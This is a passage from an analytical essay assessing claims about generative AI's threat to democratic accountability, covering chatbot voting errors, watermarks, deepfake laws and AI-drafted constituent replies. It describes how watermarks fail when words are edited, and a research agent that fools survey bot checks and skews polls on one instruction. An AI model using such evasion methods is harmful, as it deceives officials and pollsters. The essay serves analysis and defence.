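They expect this because voters have long-standing loyalties, pay little attention to politics online and are hard to reach. US campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertising in the 2024 presidential race, but across 40 earlier field experiments, campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice in general elections. Another experiment removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates.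 If well-funded professional campaigns struggle to change votes, foreign propagandists using language models probably will too.

Simon and Altay agree with Kreps and Kriner that persuasion is hard but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about elections. Their argument is the stronger one about 2024. Their evidence is less useful for predicting the effects of chatbots, because a voter can scroll past an advertisement but usually chooses to ask a chatbot a question. They also look mainly at whether AI changed election results. Kreps and Kriner claim that voters will know less about what officials have done, and election results don't show how much voters knew.

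The best-known American fakes of 2024 had little to do with what officials had done in office. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* describes robocalls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote, which could have kept some at home, and deepfakes in which Taylor Swift appeared to endorse Trump.

Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, think attention should now move from individual elections to slower changes. Their paper appeared in the same journal as Kreps and Kriner's, two years later. They predict that attempts to replace political communication with AI will erode representation, that AI will help concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy remains, and that economic trends in media and technology will further weaken trustworthy sources of information. The last prediction bears most directly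 on accountability. If a town's newspaper has closed, there may be nobody to report how the mayor voted, and voters will be badly informed even if they never see fake content.

### Voters who ask a chatbot

By the midterm elections of November 2026, some Americans were choosing to ask chatbots for political information. The essay barely discusses this. It mentions that OpenAI was consulting outside researchers on how ChatGPT should frame elected officials' positions, but it focuses mainly on malicious actors who push false content at voters.

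Fairly few people so far use AI for information about elections. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that, in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 21 percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12 percent to find out how to vote, and 10 percent to decide whom to vote for. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* presents an earlier survey of registered voters, conducted by Change Research in May, in which 15 percent were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68 percent for news articles and 53 percent for social media. The questions in the two polls differed too much to show whether use rose over the summer.

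McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for developers, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Some chatbots also recommended candidates.

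An error about a registration deadline can keep someone from voting, but it does not distort their view of an official's record. A slant in advice about candidates would be harder to notice. Suppose that 10 percent of voters use AI to choose a candidate, that they turn out at the same rate as everyone else, and that a slant shared by the popular chatbots switches one in 25 of them from one candidate to the other. The gap between the candidates would change by 0.8 percentage points, enough to decide a close race. Nobody has shown that this happened in 2026. But rival campaigns' advertisements partly cancel out because they push in opposite directions, whereas a slant in a product that millions of people use would not. Such a slant could also arise without anyone intending to deceive, so Kreps and Kriner's account of deliberate deception would not cover it.

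### Will people stop believing anything?

Kreps and Kriner's argument about trust would hold even if AI never persuaded anyone, because it requires only enough fakes to make people give up on telling true from false. Some propagandists may want this result. Kreps and McCain described a tactic of producing noise until citizens stop listening.

Trust was already low before generative AI was widely used. In a 2019 Gallup poll, 41 percent of Americans said they trusted the mass media. In June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release, Pew found that only two in ten Americans trusted the government at least most of the time. Kreps and Kriner acknowledge that trust in government had been falling for half a century and that many things contributed. A further fall since 2023 would therefore not by itself be evidence that AI was responsible. To test that, researchers would need to compare people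 who have encountered AI fakes, or heard about them, with similar people who have not.

The GPT-2 study included a small comparison of this sort, in which some readers of the AI-written immigration stories saw a disclaimer that AI had produced the text. Republicans readily accepted this about the imitation Huffington Post story and found it less credible, which fits the fear that people will use AI as an excuse to dismiss the other side. But Democrats also lowered their opinion of that story, even though it was the closest to their own politics. The disclaimer did not change their opinion of the Fox imitation, which they had hardly believed to begin with. So the disclaimer did not simply make both parties favor their own side's news. It was also accurate, and the experiment did not test whether hearing about AI makes people reject true stories.

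*AI and the Compounding Misinformation Crises* uses the term "liar's dividend," which the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined for the benefit that powerful people get when they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. An official caught on video taking a bribe could say that AI made the video. This would damage accountability directly, because voters would have true information about the official's conduct but not act on it. The excuse sounds more plausible as AI fakes become better known.

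Simon and Altay argue that alarm about AI and elections could itself reduce trust in democracy and satisfaction with it. They cite a survey of eight countries in which 84 percent of respondents worried about fakes made with AI. If they are right, essays such as Kreps and Kriner's could contribute to the loss of trust they describe, although a warning can be worth giving even if it makes people more suspicious.

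The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt that suspicious people end up believing nothing. Lin's participants knew they were talking to an AI that would try to change their minds, and many of them still moved towards the candidate they had opposed. They might even have been too trusting, given how many of the chatbots' claims were false. The Change Research survey also supports this doubt, since more than two-thirds of registered voters still expected to learn about the 2026 candidates from news articles. But people sometimes read news they don't trust, so the survey is better evidence of their habits than of their confidence in what they read.

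## The proposed remedies and how they have fared

Kreps and Kriner end their essay with three remedies: software that detects AI-written text, more responsible AI companies, and digital literacy. In the Brookings article, they add that legislators who can no longer rely on their mail could learn what the public wants from polls and town meetings.

### Detection software

AI-text detectors usually rely on patterns of phrasing. Kreps and Kriner reason that a model that can produce AI prose has also learned the patterns that distinguish it, so developers can adapt the same technology to recognise it. In the Brookings article, they cite accuracy of close to 90 percent.

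Most of the letters that such a tool flagged in an office's ordinary mail would probably be written by people. Suppose an office receives 10,000 letters, of which AI wrote 500, and the tool correctly classifies 90 percent of each kind. It flags 450 of the AI letters, but also 950 of the 9,500 human ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged letters are human. To reduce that share to one in ten, the tool could wrongly flag only about one human letter in 190. If AI had written half of the mail, the original tool would already achieve that share. Such a detector could help to confirm that a suspicious batch came from a machine, but it is a poor way to screen ordinary mail.

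Watermarks should make fewer mistakes, because the AI company puts a signal in the text on purpose. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model picks each word from a list of candidates, and often several would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey" for the weather. Normally a random number settles the choice, but with a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words settle it. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match the choices the key would have produced. A long run of matches is very unlikely to happen by chance, but a few could, so the method needs a fairly long text. It also does not work where only one word is correct.

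OpenAI announced its own text watermark in October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the check catches about 80 percent of watermarked passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, with a target of 1 percent false alarms. In the example above, if all 500 AI letters were watermarked and that long, the check would flag 400 of them and about 95 human letters. If the sender changed a quarter of the words, it would flag only 85 AI letters and the same number of human ones as before. Many letters are also shorter than 150 words. The twelve real open letters to US officials used in an experiment on answering mail averaged 97 words (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023, *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*).

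Each company's check finds only its own watermark, and a determined sender can use a downloadable model that has none. CREATe, a copyright research centre, noted that a developer has already released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark. Watermarking is also patchy in the United States. Anthropic is marking text from its new models worldwide, but Rijo reported that OpenAI would mark ChatGPT's text in the European Union and let business customers elsewhere opt in. A letter that a Californian writes with ChatGPT will therefore probably carry no watermark. OpenAI said in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that access to its detector would start with researchers, which leaves out legislators' offices for now.

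Even a perfect check could not separate a synthetic message from an AI-assisted one. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. An office that discarded marked letters would lose a letter that a constituent wrote in Spanish and had Claude translate, but keep a fake that a lobbyist's intern typed by hand. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that proofreading alone might trigger the mark, though Anthropic says that light corrections usually leave too little to detect. Mike Masnick argued on Techdirt that watermarking will most burden people who use AI properly. He is probably right about political mail, since only malicious senders have a reason to remove the mark.

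### Companies and the law

Kreps and Kriner think AI companies are responsible for what their models produce. They cite ChatGPT's refusal to explain how someone could misuse AI against nuclear command and control. Refusal is much less useful against fake mail, because a request for a letter to a senator about taxes looks innocent and the company cannot tell whether the user will sign it with their own name.

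Kreps and Kriner also called it a step in the right direction when seven AI companies agreed on voluntary safeguards with the Biden administration in July 2023. The companies promised to develop ways of marking AI-made audio and images, but not text. For text, the voluntary approach achieved little until a law replaced it. Some of the companies were already experimenting with text watermarks in 2023, and Google later began to use one. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted theirs only in 2026, and Anthropic says it did so to comply with the EU's AI Act.

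The Act's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. AI companies must mark what their systems generate so that software can recognise it. People must also label deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish on matters of public interest, as SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains. The code, which is voluntary, describes how to meet these duties. Companies had until 2 December to bring models already on the market into compliance. The labelling duty probably does not cover a private letter to a legislator, even in Europe, because the letter is not published.

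In the United States, most of the new laws concern election deepfakes. The American Prospect reported in 2026 that more than two dozen states had such laws, most of which require only disclosure. Disclosure can be easy to miss. When the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake of the Texas candidate James Talarico reading his own old posts, it put the words "AI Generated" in tiny letters in a corner.

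Even disclosure laws can fail in court. Montana requires disclaimers on negative political ads that contain AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A political committee there sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to include pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, the state began to investigate, and the committee sued. On 16 September 2026 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the judge reasoned that protecting elections is a compelling aim, but that the law restricts speech by its content and viewpoint and is not narrow enough to justify that. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reported that the committee and its treasurer, a former legislator,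 could therefore go on using AI-generated ads in the November election. The injunction protects only them, so Montana may still enforce the law against others. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, also on free-speech grounds.

Kreps has become doubtful about legislation. She told The American Prospect that it was "a noble effort" but that technology was moving so fast that lawmakers would be "addressing yesterday's problems." The pace of technology does not explain what happened in Montana, though, because anyone could have added a pride flag to a photograph with ordinary editing software twenty years ago. A legislature that acted sooner would have faced the same First Amendment problem. Laws against impersonation may last longer, because they apply whatever software the sender used.

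### Digital literacy

Kreps and Kriner's third remedy is to teach people to recognise AI text and to verify anything that seems dubious. They describe ChatGPT's writing as formulaic, like the work of a student who has learned the five-paragraph essay too well. Their example is its bland answer to a question about US missile silos. They also cite the legislators who relied on knowing how their constituents write.

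This advice assumes that AI has a recognisable style. Chatbots have habits, such as the frequent use of "quietly" that Anthropic mentions, but a sender can ask for a different style. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers surveys in character. Playing a Republican who had not finished high school, it opposed climate rules with "Govt overreach kill jobs nd raise bills." Its least-educated characters misspelled words more than three times as often as its college graduates did. A legislator looking for local speech might well find such a message more convincing than a real constituent's careful letter. Participants in Williams and colleagues' experiments were also bad at recognising AI-written text.

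Checking a claim against other sources does not depend on style, so this half of the advice should stay useful longer. Laura Zommer of Factchequeado, a Spanish-language fact-checking network, told The American Prospect that voters should look for clues but not fully trust their own ability to see them. People can send doubtful posts to the network's WhatsApp chatbot for its staff to verify. That helps with a viral video but not with a senator's mail, because no news outlet or fact-checker will have looked into whether a particular constituent exists.

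Training can also do harm if people learn suspicion without learning how to check. Kreps and Kriner recommend "trust but verify," but admit that people are less likely to check a story that suits their politics. People already dismiss true evidence as fake. Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, which works on the authenticity of digital records, gave The American Prospect the example of genuine videos of Alex Pretti confronting immigration officers, days before a fatal encounter with them in Minneapolis. Teaching people only that videos can be fake would give them another excuse to dismiss real ones. Researchers who test literacy programmes should measure belief in true stories as well as false ones, because a programme that lowered both equally would make people more cynical but no better at telling the two apart.

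### Polls and town meetings

Westwood's agent also threatens polls, which Kreps and Kriner had thought mostly safe for now. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, received an invented age, income, party and home state, remembered its earlier answers, and imitated human reading speed, mouse movements and typing errors. In 6,000 attempts at standard questions for catching bots and careless respondents, it failed ten times. Some survey designers set tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people, such as writing code in FORTRAN, but the agent declined almost all of them, as most people would.

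One added instruction to favour Republicans raised the agent's support for the party's 2028 presidential candidate from 38 to 97 percent, but the agent still reported its characters' party membership accurately. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign. Those polls averaged about 1,600 people, and a poll of a legislator's district would usually be smaller and easier to tip. If 400 people split 52 to 48 percent, adding 17 fake respondents is enough to reverse the result.

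Westwood did not show that his agent could get into a real polling panel and stay there. Five survey researchers object in *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) that good panels keep records of each member's devices and behaviour over many surveys, so a fake member would need a believable history. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that looked for AI responses in survey data. Its detector flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but about 16 percent of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Most of the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts, because their answers were poor, whereas chatbots that the researchers tried on the same survey outperformed people.

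The detector came from Prolific, a survey company that funded the study and has an obvious interest in the result. In a trial, it identified all 125 surveys that AI completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people completed, although with so few human surveys the true false-alarm rate could still be 2 or 3 percent. Prolific has not let outside researchers test the detector, and Westwood has not released his agent's code, so outsiders cannot check the main evidence on either side. Online polls can also go wrong without AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people abroad who fill in surveys for money and whose answers look like a bot's.

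For now, Kreps and Kriner's statement about polls holds for carefully run ones. Westwood himself thinks that polls which draw their samples from postal addresses or random telephone numbers are probably immune. But these polls are expensive, and few state legislators could commission one on every issue they get emails about.

Town meetings, the other fallback, are hard to fake if people attend in person. Kreps and Kriner recommend them as a way to hear from those "most animated about an issue," which means hearing mostly from the people who already write letters. Neblo (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, favours online meetings in which an office invites ordinary constituents to question and debate with their representative. He told Congress that previously disengaged people prepared, turned up and contributed more than those who already call the office. He also reported that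 94 percent of participants found the meetings very valuable for democracy and would attend another, but these participants had chosen to come, and Neblo has spent two decades developing the format. He says that offices lack the time and resources to hold such meetings regularly, so the meetings cannot replace the daily mail.

### Checking who sent a message

An office could instead verify the sender, regardless of who wrote the message. Planning Magazine reported that the South Coast air district, which received the disputed emails about gas appliances, is considering human verification for every submission. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, recommends that government bodies verify human activity where feasible, with attention to accessibility and privacy.

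Simple forms of verification would not have stopped the cases described above. A puzzle that tests whether the visitor is human does not show that the person named on the comment agreed to it. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (Jain, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2023) notes that bots tend to solve such puzzles faster than people do, so the puzzles may not even keep bots out. Planners interviewed by Planning Magazine suggested asking for a ZIP code, which residents can easily supply, but so can anyone who has bought a list of names and addresses.

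Stronger checks can establish who the sender is. Jain and colleagues compare government digital identities such as Estonia's, face or iris scans, logins through companies such as Google, and networks in which people vouch for one another. A government identity is efficient, but it would let the state record who said what. A stolen iris scan, unlike a stolen password, cannot be replaced. Jain and colleagues would prefer a system that combines many sources and lets people prove one fact, such as where they live, without revealing the rest, but they concede that no perfect version exists at scale.

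Identity checks would also burden honest people. A worker who wants to tell an agency that her employer ignores safety rules may stay silent if she must first prove her identity. Online comments became common during the pandemic and made it easier for carers, shift workers and disabled people to take part, but each extra step will stop some of them from commenting. The best compromise seems to be one planner's suggestion to check people's identity first and then let them comment anonymously. This would stop most uses of stolen and invented names, provided the check is strong and people trust the agency to keep their details safe.

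California's SB 1159 would let agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. Under one part of the bill, AI systems do not count as members of the public, which an agency can enforce by verifying senders. But an agency that tried to identify AI-generated feedback from its wording would need a detector, and would end up ignoring some real residents who had used AI to help them write.

### AI that answers the mail

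Kreps and Kriner also want officials to use AI to find inauthentic messages and to sort constituents' concerns. Kreps made a similar proposal in her slides for the president's science advisers. Using AI to find inauthentic messages has all the limits of detectors. Sorting concerns looks more promising, because an office can sort letters by subject without knowing who wrote them. The British government has a tool called Consult for summarising public input. In Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation*, Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies parliament, says that people still need to check whether the themes such a tool finds are accurate. A summary would also repeat the message of a fake campaign, and might make the campaign look more respectable.

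AI can draft replies as well. In a 2023 study described in The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023), Kreps and Maurice Jakesch tested how constituents would react. Participants read several replies to a constituent's message and rated whether they could trust the legislator. Some replies were written by AI alone, some by AI with human oversight, some by a person with AI support, and some by a person alone, while others were generic boilerplate. The researchers told only some participants about the AI. Boilerplate did badly, while replies that involved AI increased trust, especially when a person had also worked on them.

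Fu and colleagues, who included Kreps and Jakesch, studied the people who write the replies. They asked 120 participants to act as legislators' staff and answer three emails each. One group wrote unaided, another could request single sentences from GPT-3, and a third could request a full draft. People with full drafts finished in 8.5 minutes on average, while those without help took 16.4. Sentence suggestions saved no significant time because people spent so long choosing among them. A separate group of 1,000 people then rated the replies for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Replies based on full drafts scored 0.69, GPT-3's unedited drafts 0.62, unaided replies 0.57, and real legislators' boilerplate 0.24.

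The participants were not real staff, and the researchers chose letters on subjects that were not very divisive. A real office's replies would also have to state the legislator's position correctly, which readers in the experiment could not judge. Human oversight was also often limited. About three-quarters of the words in the replies came from the AI's draft, and participants sent a quarter of the drafts unchanged.

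Kreps says that offices should disclose their use of AI, but readers in the drafting study seemed to find replies slightly less helpful when a label mentioned it, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Schilke (2026) cites research in which people lost trust when they disclosed their use of AI. Participants in the drafting study were keen to use full AI drafts for their own email, but less comfortable with their legislator doing so.

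Faster replies would please constituents, but officials would not learn what constituents want just by replying faster. An office that used AI to summarise and answer its mail could reply to everyone without anyone there reading a letter. Kreps and Kriner assumed in 2020 that a reply suggested someone had believed the message, but that assumption would no longer hold for such an office.
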